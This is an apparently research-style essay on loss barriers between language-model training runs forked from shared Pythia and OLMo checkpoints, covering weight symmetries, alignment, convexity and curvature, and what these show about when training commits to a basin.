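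How far the copies move after the fork seems to affect all of these results. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small, restricted correction to them. The barrier grew with the length of fine-tuning, but stayed below 0.35 even after five times the reference length, when the models had clearly overfitted. The paper suggests that the restricted correction keeps them in the pretrained model's basin. Similarly, when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used LoRA for the continuations from 62.5% of the run, the spread was two to four times smaller than with ordinary training from the same checkpoint. LoRA siblings would therefore take less compute than full continuations but be a misleading substitute, because they could look committed when the parent was not.

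DiLoCo (Douillard and colleagues, 2023), a training method, benefits from the same dependence on distance. It trains copies of a model separately for short periods and combines their changes after each period.

### Pythia and OLMo 2 continued from several steps

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) is the known example of forking Pythia and OLMo 2 at a series of pretraining steps, although it did so for another purpose. It studies how language models come to extend a property of one thing to related things, as when someone who learns a fact about robins assumes that it holds for sparrows. Each continuation started from a released checkpoint and resumed the original text exactly where the parent had left off. The learning rates came from the released optimizer files and were held constant for the 10,000 steps of each continuation.

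When the paper compared starting points from different stages of pretraining, it used one learning rate for all of them: 0.0003 for Pythia-160M and 0.0004 for OLMo 2 1B, so the learning rate can't explain why an early checkpoint behaves differently from a late one. A barrier experiment could copy this design by training two continuations from each checkpoint on new data orders, then annealing both briefly before comparing them. As with a reset schedule, finding no barrier between a late pair would then be stronger evidence of commitment than the same result under Pythia's original schedule.

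## What a found barrier would establish

Suppose that two siblings forked at step 2,000 of a Pythia run finish with a barrier of 1.4 nats between them (an invented number). It is tempting to conclude that at step 2,000 the run had not yet settled what it would learn. But a barrier is a fact about weights, and the conclusion is about what a model knows and does. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

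1. The siblings trained equally well.
2. The barrier is larger than the barriers between control runs.
3. The barrier does not come from a symmetry, which is a way of rearranging the weights that leaves the model's output unchanged.
4. Models in separate linearly connected basins compute different functions.
5. The differences between those functions matter for behaviour.

Good experimental practice can take care of equal training and controls. The premises about symmetry, function and behaviour are much less secure.

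### Equal training and controls

If one sibling had a loss spike and never recovered, a barrier might only show that a damaged network mixes badly with a healthy one. Checking that the siblings have matching held-out losses rules out most such cases. Siblings with the same average loss could still differ, with one better at code and worse at fiction, and comparing their losses on each kind of text would reveal this. A reliable difference on any kind of text would be direct evidence that the siblings had learned different things, whether or not there was a barrier.

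Replays show whether the new data order produced the barrier, but the run can be called unsettled even if the data order wasn't the cause. If rounding errors alone can produce a barrier, the outcome was still open. A faulty restart is a more serious problem, because it could separate siblings after the parent was no longer likely to change basin.

Averaging partly unrelated weights also shrinks them, which could add to a barrier regardless of what the siblings learned. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, correct for this by rescaling each layer of a mixture to its original variance. Doing the same to the midpoint of two siblings would take minutes. If the rescaled midpoint worked well, shrinkage would explain most of the barrier. Yao and colleagues warn that rescaling alone does not guarantee a low loss, so it would not be surprising if the midpoint still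 worked badly.

### How a symmetry can produce a barrier

Take a network with one input $x$ and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs:

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,w_1x)+\max(0,\,w_2x).$$

With $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$, one neuron handles positive inputs, the other handles negative ones, and the network computes $|x|$. Swapping the neurons gives $w_1=-1$ and $w_2=1$, and the network still computes $|x|$. But the midpoint of these two networks has $w_1=w_2=0$ and outputs zero for every input. These two networks therefore have a barrier between them even though they compute the same function. The barrier disappears if one swaps the second network's neurons back before averaging.

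Each layer of Pythia-160M has 3,072 such neurons in its feed-forward part, and the number of possible orders has more than 9,000 digits. Reordering alone can produce barriers of a realistic size. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Entezari and colleagues shuffled the neurons of a single trained image classifier. The shuffled copies were in separate basins, with barriers much like those between independently trained networks.

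#### Symmetries of transformers

Pythia and OLMo are transformers, which have more symmetries than a plain stack of layers. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and heads can swap places just as neurons can.

There are also symmetries inside each head. A head calculates how strongly to link two tokens using a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and only their product matters. If the matrices were the single numbers 2 and 3, the product would be 6, and 6 and 1 would do equally well. Averaging the two versions gives 4 and 2, whose product is 8. For real matrices, any invertible matrix $M$ gives an equivalent head:

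$$W_Q'=W_QM,\qquad W_K'=W_KM^{-\top},\qquad W_Q'W_K'^{\top}=W_QW_K^{\top}.$$

The same applies to the pair of matrices that determines what information the head passes on. Pythia's position encoding restricts the choice of $M$ for queries and keys.

Finally, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Rotating the stream leaves the model's output unchanged if every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it undoes it. Li and Shen show that this equivalence is exact after merging the normalization layers' scaling factors into the neighbouring weights. A rotation can be by any angle, so an alignment method has to search a continuous range as well as a list of possible orders.

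### Aligning independently trained language models

Aligning two networks means looking for symmetries that bring their weights into a common arrangement before mixing them. According to *BUMP*, an influential early success with image classifiers needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal. Researchers later extended alignment to transformers. Among these, vision models seem easier to align than language models, according to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026).

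In June 2026, Li and Shen reported aligning language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They first use weight matching to choose an order for the heads and neurons and a rotation of the residual stream that make the two models' weights as similar as possible. They then keep the order fixed and train both models' continuous transformations on Wikipedia text. Each training step mixes the models in a random proportion and adjusts the transformations to lower the mixture's loss. The transformations do not change what either model computes on its own.

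The last column of the table is calculated from the perplexities that Li and Shen report. It gives the highest loss on the aligned line minus the mean loss of the best points on either side of the peak.

| Models | Barrier before (nats) | Barrier after (nats) | Rise from the best points (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 9.89 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 70M | 5.90 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
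| Pythia 410M | 4.99 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 5.91 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| OLMo 7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 1.65 |

Alignment removed 81% to 99% of each barrier. Most of the barrier between separate runs therefore seems to reflect how the models arrange their weights, so a raw barrier of several nats between early siblings would be weak evidence that they had learned different things.

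However, the remaining barriers are probably larger than they look. After alignment, mixtures close to either end usually predict Wikipedia text better than the original models do, probably because training the transformations on Wikipedia text also adapted the mixtures to it. For the 6.9B pair, the loss first falls by 0.31 nats and then rises to its peak at the midpoint. For most Pythia sizes, the loss in the middle of the line is about half a nat higher than for the adapted mixtures near the ends.

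The aligned mixtures also did much worse than the original models on multiple-choice questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original 1B model scored 83.9%, the mixture without alignment 35.5% and the aligned mixture 64.4%. On PIQA, which tests the choice of the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday task, alignment raised the score only from 54.4% to 56.4%, compared with 71.0% for the original. Li and Shen attribute this partly to limited training of the transformations. The gap could also mean that the two models differ in ways that have little effect on the loss on Wikipedia.

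### Whether siblings need aligning

There is no reason to expect two runs with different random starting weights to use the same neuron for the same role. Siblings start as copies, so they could end up as reordered versions of each other only if whole groups of neurons swapped roles after the fork. That seems unlikely after a late fork, but it is harder to rule out near step 0, when neurons have barely specialized.

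Some evidence from image classifiers supports this. Sharma and colleagues found a reordering of neurons that aligned two finished VGG-16 networks, then applied it to checkpoints from throughout the two runs. The error barrier was 3 to 8 percentage points at every stage, compared with about 70 between the finished networks before alignment. If neurons had often switched functions during training, a reordering that worked at the end should have failed earlier. Kwok and colleagues also found that aligning neurons did not lower the barriers between their perturbed copies.

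Biggs and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment barely helped networks with a shared start, and their own language model branches didn't need it. Every mixture they tested had a loss at least 0.0067 nats below a straight line between the losses of its two endpoints. But these branches had no barrier, so we can't infer from them how alignment would affect siblings that have one.

Siblings could also drift apart along the continuous symmetries, even if no neurons swap functions. This drift does not change the output, so the loss has no gradient that would reverse it. Small drifts are fairly harmless. In the example with 2 and 3, a drift to 2.2 and about 2.73 keeps the product at 6, and averaging the two versions gives a product of 6.01. Only a large drift would cause a serious barrier, but nobody appears to have measured how far pretraining siblings drift along these symmetries.

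A barrier between siblings is therefore less likely to come from a symmetry than one between unrelated runs. Aligning the siblings is still worth trying, since it takes far less compute than training them. Li and Shen aligned each of the smaller Pythia pairs on a single GPU in several hours to a day. It would be best to measure the barrier after alignment on a different kind of text from the one used to align the models.

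### Why a failed alignment proves little

If alignment removes the barrier, the siblings differed mainly in the arrangement of their weights. If the barrier remains, the search may have missed a symmetry that would have removed it. Practical methods only approximate the best order of neurons, because finding it is NP-hard and nobody knows an efficient exact method for large networks.

Sharma and colleagues show that a search can fail even when a solution exists. Weight matching could not align their networks before about epoch 80, but the neuron permutation they found at the end of training worked on those same early checkpoints. They therefore don't treat a failed search as evidence for or against linear connectivity.

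Li and Shen's results show how misleading a failed search could be for language models. Weight matching alone reduced the barrier between the 160M Pythia models only from 6.28 to 6.04 nats, and it raised the barrier between the 410M models from 4.99 to 5.65. These results alone would have suggested that symmetries explained almost none of the barrier. But training the transformations of one 160M model reduced the barrier to 0.27, and training those of both reduced it to 0.18. Li and Shen prove that any solution reached by transforming both models can also be reached by transforming one, so the final improvement came from an easier search. Some of the remaining 0.18 nats may therefore also be due to imperfect searching.

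A researcher can test the search method on a case with a known answer by copying one sibling, scrambling the copy with random symmetries, and trying to align it with the original. If the method removes that barrier but not the one between the siblings, the failure is stronger evidence that no alignment would remove the siblings' barrier. It is still not proof, because the scrambled copy has an exact match to find, whereas two siblings would have an approximate one at best.

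### Curved paths around a barrier

Even a barrier that remains after alignment describes only one straight line. Groups led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov found curved low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers in 2018. As Yao and colleagues describe it, Draxler's group started with the straight line and repeatedly bent it by adding points and moving them to lower loss. Garipov's group used simple curves such as

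$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_C+t^2\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two trained networks. Training adjusts a third set of weights, $\theta_C$, until the loss is low along the whole curve.

Yao and colleagues recently found low-loss paths between pairs of networks for two other kinds of model, an image generator and a small network that matches pictures with captions. They built each path in many short steps towards the second network, with some retraining after each step. In several layers, the path ended near the second network's weights but not exactly at them.

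A barrier between siblings is therefore a rise in loss along the straight line between their weights, and a curved path may well connect them without that rise. Such a path would not show that the siblings are alike. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) argue from earlier proofs that, in a large enough network, a continuous low-loss path exists even between two models that make their predictions in completely different ways.

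### From separate basins to different functions

Lubana and colleagues nevertheless see a close link between straight-line barriers and function. They call two models mechanistically similar if their performance withstands the same changes to the input. For example, a classifier that recognises animals by their shape still works if the background changes, while one that relies on the background does not. They conjecture that if two trained models are not linearly connected, even allowing for symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar.

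To test this, they added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that gave away the class. Networks trained with the boxes learned to use them and ignore the rest of the picture, while networks trained without boxes used the picture. Curved low-loss paths joined the two kinds of network, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after alignment.

This shows that models built to differ can have a barrier between them. The conjecture is the reverse, that a barrier implies a difference, and their fine-tuning experiments test it more directly. They took networks trained on images with boxes and continued training them on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the networks mostly stayed linearly connected to the originals and kept relying on boxes. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped relying on boxes.

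The conjecture held in those cases, but a higher learning rate moves a network further and could have caused both changes independently. Training on the new data also favored a change in how the networks worked. Pretraining siblings are trained on the same text in a different order, with no planted shortcut to learn or unlearn. Lubana and colleagues prove the conjecture only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data.

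They also tried creating a barrier deliberately. During fine-tuning, one penalty raised the loss between the new network and the original, and another discouraged differences between how the network represented images with and without boxes. In one test, they kept each box but replaced the picture around it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still gave the class indicated by the box 83% of the time. With the two penalties, this fell to 9%, about the level of guessing. Both penalties were important, so the result does not show that creating a barrier is enough by itself to change a mechanism in the desired way.

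*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found a similar link without planting any cues, in copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. Copies fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another formed two clusters with barriers between them, and one cluster relied much more on whether the sentences shared words. Matching neurons between copies suggested no reordering, which makes a symmetry a less likely explanation for the barriers, but the clusters also differed slightly in ordinary test accuracy.

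### The case that different weights do the same job

Li and Shen draw almost the opposite conclusion from their own results, taking the success of alignment as a sign that separate runs converge on functionally similar solutions. They connect this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that different models increasingly represent the world in the same way. If they are right, a barrier between siblings could mostly reflect accidental differences in how their weights are arranged, with the data and architecture having largely determined before the fork what both would learn.

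A small predictive spread between siblings would support this view, but the spread is an average and could hide large differences on rare inputs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia models with different seeds disagree most persistently about rare words. Successful alignment also does not prove that two networks compute similar functions. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies merged networks in which the two original models' computations run almost independently. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* describes recent work suggesting that this near-independence can make very wide networks linearly connected without any alignment. The merged network then works because it approximately contains both models, which need not resemble each other.

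### Testing whether the difference matters

Comparing the siblings' behaviour directly would be better evidence than either argument. Suppose ten siblings from one fork fall into two basins of five. If siblings in the same basin answer questions more alike than siblings in different basins, a sibling's basin helps predict its behaviour. There are 126 ways to divide ten siblings into two groups of five, so a perfect match between basins and behaviour would be unlikely by chance. A perfect match among five siblings split three and two would be much weaker evidence, because there are only ten such divisions.

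At an early fork, every sibling might land in its own basin, which would make this comparison impossible. The alternative is to compare them with connected siblings from later forks, but those have less time to diverge and might behave more alike for that reason alone.

Behavioural tests could also support the original conclusion without a barrier. If siblings forked at step 2,000 reliably answer some kind of question differently, the run had not settled those answers by step 2,000. A barrier can't replace these tests, but it is still useful for deciding where to look, because measuring it takes little compute and doesn't require guessing in advance which behaviours might differ.

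### The strongest supportable claim

Suppose that the two siblings from the opening example have matching losses, that replays from the same fork are connected, and that an alignment method which passed the scrambling test leaves a barrier of 1.1 nats (also invented). The researcher could then write:

> Under these training settings, this run's state at step 2,000 did not determine which linearly connected low-loss region the run would reach. Changing only the order of the remaining text produced two equally good models with a barrier of 1.4 nats between them on held-out text, and 1.1 nats remained after aligning the models with the stated method.

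This claim applies to one parent and one kind of noise. It does not establish that the siblings learned different facts or skills, or use different mechanisms. It does not rule out a curved low-loss path between them, or a symmetry that the search missed. It also does not show that any particular behaviour, such as whether the model answers honestly, was still undecided at step 2,000. Finding out when the basin did become fixed would require forks from later checkpoints.

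## What a missing barrier would establish

If two reordered siblings are forked later in the same run, say at step 16,000, the loss might stay flat along the line between them. This would suggest that the run's outcome was already fixed by then. That is a stronger claim than the one a barrier supports, because a few siblings can end up in the same basin by chance.

The conclusion also assumes that the siblings had enough time and a high enough learning rate to separate, and that reordering the text affects training much as the disturbances of interest would. It assumes that flat loss along the line between siblings means they share a basin, and that models in one basin compute the same function. Applying the result to a bigger model assumes that size makes no difference.

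### Room to separate

As Frankle and colleagues note, siblings forked at the last step are trivially connected. A simple bound shows why those forked shortly before it usually are too. Let $d$ be the distance between two finished siblings, and let $h$ be the strongest downward bend of the loss anywhere on the line between them (the most negative second derivative, with the minus sign dropped). The barrier then has a ceiling:

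$$B_{\text{sloped}}\le\tfrac18\,h\,d^2.$$

The right-hand side is the height of a parabola that bends downwards at the constant rate $h$, and no curve that bends less than this can rise further above its ends. For a given $h$, halving the distance between the siblings cuts this bound to a quarter. Late forks leave the siblings closer together, so they push the barrier towards zero even in a run that has not committed to a basin.

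A fork at 90% of a Pythia run leaves about 2% of the summed learning rate. If the distance between siblings shrank in proportion, the ceiling would be 0.04% of its value for a fork at the start. The siblings move partly at random, so the distance shrinks less than proportionally, but the ceiling is still lower for a later fork. A flat line at a late fork therefore needs to be compared with an early pair at the same summed learning rate.

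### A flat line is not yet a convex region

It is natural to picture connected siblings as lying in one bowl. In a bowl, every mixture of the siblings has a low loss, including mixtures of three or more. Juneja and colleagues make this precise with a tolerance $\epsilon$. A region is an $\epsilon$-convex basin if, for any points $w_1,\dots,w_k$ in it and any proportions $\alpha_i\ge 0$ that add up to 1,

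$$L\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i w_i\Big)\le\epsilon+\sum_i\alpha_i L(w_i).$$

Flat loss along the lines between pairs of siblings is necessary, but not sufficient, for the loss to be flat across all mixtures of their weights. For example, three siblings could each have a loss of 2.80 nats, while a mixture with proportions $a$, $b$ and $c$ has a loss of $2.80+8.1\,abc$. The loss is then flat on the line between any two siblings, because the third proportion is zero, but it rises to 3.10 nats at the equal mixture of all three.

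Something like this happens in real networks. Juneja and colleagues mapped the loss on planes through three fine-tuned BERT models. Even when all three came from the same cluster, the plane had an area of higher loss in the middle, though it was smaller than for models from different clusters. Kwok and colleagues treat a flat line as necessary for a convex region, and say that they need extra assumptions to infer a shared basin from it.

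Testing this on a language model takes almost no extra compute. With five siblings, a researcher can evaluate the average of each of the ten groups of three, and of all five, alongside the lines between the ten pairs. If the siblings are aligned first, they all have to be aligned to one common arrangement. Sharma and colleagues distinguish weak connectivity, where each pair can be aligned separately, from strong connectivity, where the whole set forms a convex region after alignment. They note that experiments had mostly shown only weak connectivity.

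A line with no barrier between its ends can also have a hump between two dips. If the loss runs 2.80, 2.70, 2.78, 2.70, 2.80 along the line, the barrier is zero, yet the loss rises by 0.08 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues' convexity gap detects this hump because it measures the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. It can be calculated from the same grid of losses, without new evaluations.

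For image classifiers, the convex picture seems to hold in at least some cases. *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks* (Yunis et al., 2022) found a many-dimensional region of low loss spanned by the end points of several runs that had shared their early training. However, simple measures of convexity showed no obvious change when training committed to that region. Inspecting the loss landscape at a checkpoint is therefore unlikely to replace training siblings from that checkpoint.

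### Curvature between connected siblings

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (December 2025), Luca Di Carlo, Chase Goddard and David Schwab argue that trained networks can stay apart even when no rise in loss separates them. They propose that the loss stays level along a path between the networks, but the low-loss region around it narrows in the middle, and noisy training drifts out of the narrow part.

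They illustrate it with a point moving in two dimensions. Let $y$ be its position along the valley and $x$ its distance from the centre line, with a loss of

$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2.$$

The loss is zero everywhere on the centre line, and $g(y)$ sets how steep the walls are at each position. Noise of strength $T$ keeps knocking the point sideways, so that $x^2$ averages $T/g(y)$. Whenever the point is off the centre line, the walls also push it towards wherever they are less steep. Averaged over the sideways motion, this push is the same as if the valley floor itself had a slope, with height

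$$V_{\text{eff}}(y)=\tfrac{T}{2}\ln g(y).$$

The paper omits the factor of one half, which changes the size of the push but not its direction. If the walls are four times as steep in the middle as at the ends, the point spends half as much time in the middle as in an equally long stretch at either end. If twenty sideways directions all steepen like this, it spends about a millionth as much time there. A network has many sideways directions, so a modest narrowing could confine it. In training, $T$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

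#### The push on curved paths

Di Carlo and colleagues first studied Wide ResNet-16-4 image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10. They joined pairs of classifiers by curved low-loss paths and measured the curvature of the loss at points along each path, mainly by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Curvature rose sharply away from the ends of the paths, although the loss was often lower in the interior than at the ends.

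They then started training from points partway along a path. Every few steps, they moved the network back to the nearest point on the path, so that it could slide along the path but not leave it. The networks slid back to the nearer end, in one case even though the loss rose on the way. They slid faster with small batches and high learning rates, as the toy model predicts, and Adam responded to the curvature more strongly than plain SGD.

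#### The splitting experiment

Di Carlo and colleagues ran a forking experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, in which siblings shared their data order up to a *splitting epoch*. They measured the loss and the largest curvature along the straight lines between finished siblings, then divided each quantity's highest value on a line by its lowest.

For early splits, the loss varied more along the line than the curvature did. For later splits, the loss was nearly flat, but the curvature still had a bump in the middle and varied more than the loss. The pattern was the same for ResNet-20 and the much deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that rises in loss determine the broad region early in training, and that curvature later helps determine the final position within it.

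If this is right, a loss barrier of zero shows only that no hill in the loss separates the siblings, not that further training would ever take one to where the other ended. Two siblings could share a basin as defined here and still be confined to different parts of it. In that case, which part each would end up in was still undecided at the fork.

The evidence for siblings is weaker than for curved paths, though. The experiments that measured the push directly used separately trained networks, so for siblings there is a bump in curvature but no measured drift. The comparison of ratios is also hard to interpret, because doubling the loss and doubling the curvature are not equal obstacles. Nor would it carry over to language models unchanged. If siblings have losses of 2.80 and 2.82 nats and the peak between them is 2.95, the loss ratio is only 1.05, despite a clear barrier. Di Carlo and colleagues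 stress that the bumps in curvature are not literal barriers, since noise could in principle carry a network across, and that their choice of paths may bias the result.

Nobody appears to have measured this curvature between siblings of a language model. For Pythia-160M, estimating the largest eigenvalue at 11 points would take roughly an hour on one H100, using 50 rounds of the standard method and a million tokens per round. The push may be weaker in Pythia than in image classifiers because its batches are large and its learning rate is low by the end of training, although its use of Adam is a reason to expect a stronger push.

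### One basin, more than one function

Siblings that share a convex, evenly curved region can still behave differently. A barrier is an average over text, and most text is unrelated to any particular behaviour. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some behaviour, and the mixtures' loss on those tokens is 3 nats higher than the siblings'. The average loss rises by only 0.0003 nats, far below even a strict threshold of 0.02. A researcher studying a specific behaviour should therefore measure the barrier on text that exercises it as well as on general text.

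Several measurements show connected networks behaving differently. Fort and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed on some images despite sharing a basin. Yunis et al. report that the networks at the end points of one low-loss region had few correct predictions in common, although each was highly accurate. Some of this is expected when counting only predictions that every network got right, since ten classifiers with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes would all be right on only 35% of images. But independent mistakes would be unexpected from networks that compute the same function.

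In Juneja and colleagues' language experiments, loss on the ordinary task stayed low along a straight line between two of the BERT models that relied on shared words, but loss on sentence pairs designed to expose this shortcut fell markedly towards the middle. Models in the same basin therefore handled those pairs quite differently. Accuracy did not improve consistently, however, so some of the models in between may have been less confident in their mistakes without making fewer. Models near the edge of a cluster also behaved a little more like those in the other cluster, which suggests that behaviour varies continuously within a basin.

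*BUMP* offers indirect evidence from aligned image classifiers. Accuracy rose slightly near the ends of the line between two networks, but not when the researchers moved the same distance in a random direction. The gains therefore depended on the second network, which suggests that it had learned something the first had not. These networks were trained separately, so moving one sibling toward another might produce smaller gains.

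Lubana and colleagues' theoretical conjecture doesn't close this gap either, because it covers only models that are not connected. They allow that two models could rely on different features of equal complexity, produce similar patterns of internal activity, and so be linearly connected. Barez and colleagues also warn that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that the models share mechanisms.

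### Stronger disturbances than a reshuffle

Reordering the training text changes when each gradient is applied but not the gradients' average direction. Changing the mixture of text shifts that average, which pushes the weights the same way at every step. Random pushes partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the sum of steady pushes grows in proportion to the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, a steady push only 1% as large as the random ones moves the weights about as far as all the random ones together. This estimate ignores how the loss pulls the weights back, but it shows why staying in the same basin after a reshuffle is weak evidence that a run would stay there on a different mixture of text.

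Changing the training text late in a run can still change a model considerably, as the reversal of Pythia-6.9B's gender bias showed. Biggs and colleagues' late copies stayed in the same basin even when trained on text as different as French and code, but what they learned was clearly not fixed at the fork.

Larger perturbations of the weights can also undo an apparent commitment. Kwok and colleagues found that even networks that were stable to ordinary training noise separated under strong enough perturbations. They caution that results obtained with training noise may not apply to other kinds of perturbation.

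Their method suggests that, instead of reporting only "no barrier", a researcher could perturb one replay at each fork by increasing amounts until a barrier appears, and report the size needed. This margin of stability would distinguish a checkpoint that barely withstands a reshuffle from one that would withstand a perturbation a hundred times larger. Even by this measure, a very late fork would look robust partly because little training remains to amplify the perturbation.

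A high learning rate is another kind of intervention, because it makes every later step larger and noisier. In the fine-tuning experiments of Lubana and colleagues, a barrier appeared only at the large rate. Finding no barrier between siblings trained on Pythia's own schedule is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer raises the rate again to continue training on new data. That developer would change both the data and the learning rate, and a sibling-run experiment could test this directly by continuing the siblings' training in the same way.

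### From a 160M model to a 7B one

The affordable experiments use small models, but most interest is in large ones. Suppose Pythia-160M committed at step 10,000, as in the invented example of bisection. By then it had trained on 21 billion tokens, which is 7% of its run and about 130 tokens per weight. OLMo 2 7B trained on 4 trillion tokens at about 4.2 million per step. The equivalent point in its run depends entirely on what one matches:

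| Quantity matched | Step in OLMo 2 7B | Tokens | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5,000 | 21 billion | 0.5% |
| Steps | 10,000 | 42 billion | 1% |
| Fraction of training | 67,000 | 280 billion | 7% |
| Tokens per weight | 220,000 | 920 billion | 23% |

The latest of these points is more than forty times as far into the run as the earliest. Matching by steps makes sense if commitment depends on the number of updates, for instance because it follows the end of warmup, while matching by tokens makes sense if the model has to see a certain amount of text before it commits.

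Results from image classifiers give some support to matching by fraction of training. VGG-16 had processed about 130,000 images when it became stable and Inception-v3 about 36 million, a 280-fold difference. The fraction of training completed at that point varies only thirteenfold across these two networks and the two ResNets. But that is still a wide range, and the networks differed in dataset, architecture and length of training.

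*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* is a closer guide, though it measures predictive spread in byte-level language models, not barriers. Its models all trained on the same amount of text per parameter, so forks at the same fraction of training also matched on that measure. Siblings forked early kept a similar share of the spread between unrelated runs at most model sizes, but siblings from the latest fork, at 62.5% of training, kept a larger share in larger models. Spread between unrelated runs fell with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.134}$, while spread between the latest siblings fell only as $N^{-0.039}$. Extending both trends from 170 million parameters to 7 billion would raise the latest siblings' share from 0.38 to about 0.55. This is a reason for caution and not a forecast, because it extrapolates fortyfold from five model sizes with one parent run each.

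Other evidence suggests that larger models commit earlier. Kwok and colleagues' most stable image classifier was a wider one, and Sharma and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently wide networks can all be connected at once after alignment. Findings from small image classifiers have also failed to carry over to language models. In ResNet-20, siblings further apart in weight space had predictably higher barriers, but Kwok and colleagues found little or no such relationship in fine-tuned language models. It is therefore unknown even whether larger models commit earlier or later.

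Within Pythia, the choice of match matters little, because every model size uses the same batch size, number of steps and data. The sizes still differ in tokens per weight, with about 1,900 for the 160M model and 43 for the 6.9B one. If the larger model committed later, the cause could be its size or its shorter training relative to that size. Experiments on small models can separate these explanations with little compute. With a constant learning rate and a fixed warmup, doubling the length of a run distinguishes a fixed step from a fixed fraction, and doubling the batch size distinguishes steps from tokens. Until someone has run these experiments, a 160M result is best used to place the first forks in a 7B run, and those forks should cover the whole range in the table.

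### Reading barriers and behaviour together

A barrier between siblings, or the lack of one, doesn't settle how they behave, so the most useful experiment measures barrier and behavior together. Both measurements need a baseline. Siblings behave alike if they differ on the chosen tests about as little as two replays from a late fork do, and differently if the gap between them is closer to the gap between independent runs. The interpretations below assume that the siblings have matching losses and that a pair of replays from the same fork is connected.

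| | Siblings behave alike | Siblings behave differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Barrier** | Data order could still change the basin, but the tested behaviour did not depend on it. The data may have determined that behaviour, the siblings may differ mainly in how their weights are arranged, or the tests may have missed a difference. | Both the basin and the behaviour were still open at the fork. Showing that one goes with the other takes several siblings in each basin. |
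| **No barrier** | The checkpoint was enough to settle both for most reorderings of the text, provided that the siblings had room to separate. New data, a higher learning rate or another model size could still give a different result. | The basin was settled but the behaviour was not. The commitment point comes too early to serve as the point after which a check of that behaviour stays valid. |
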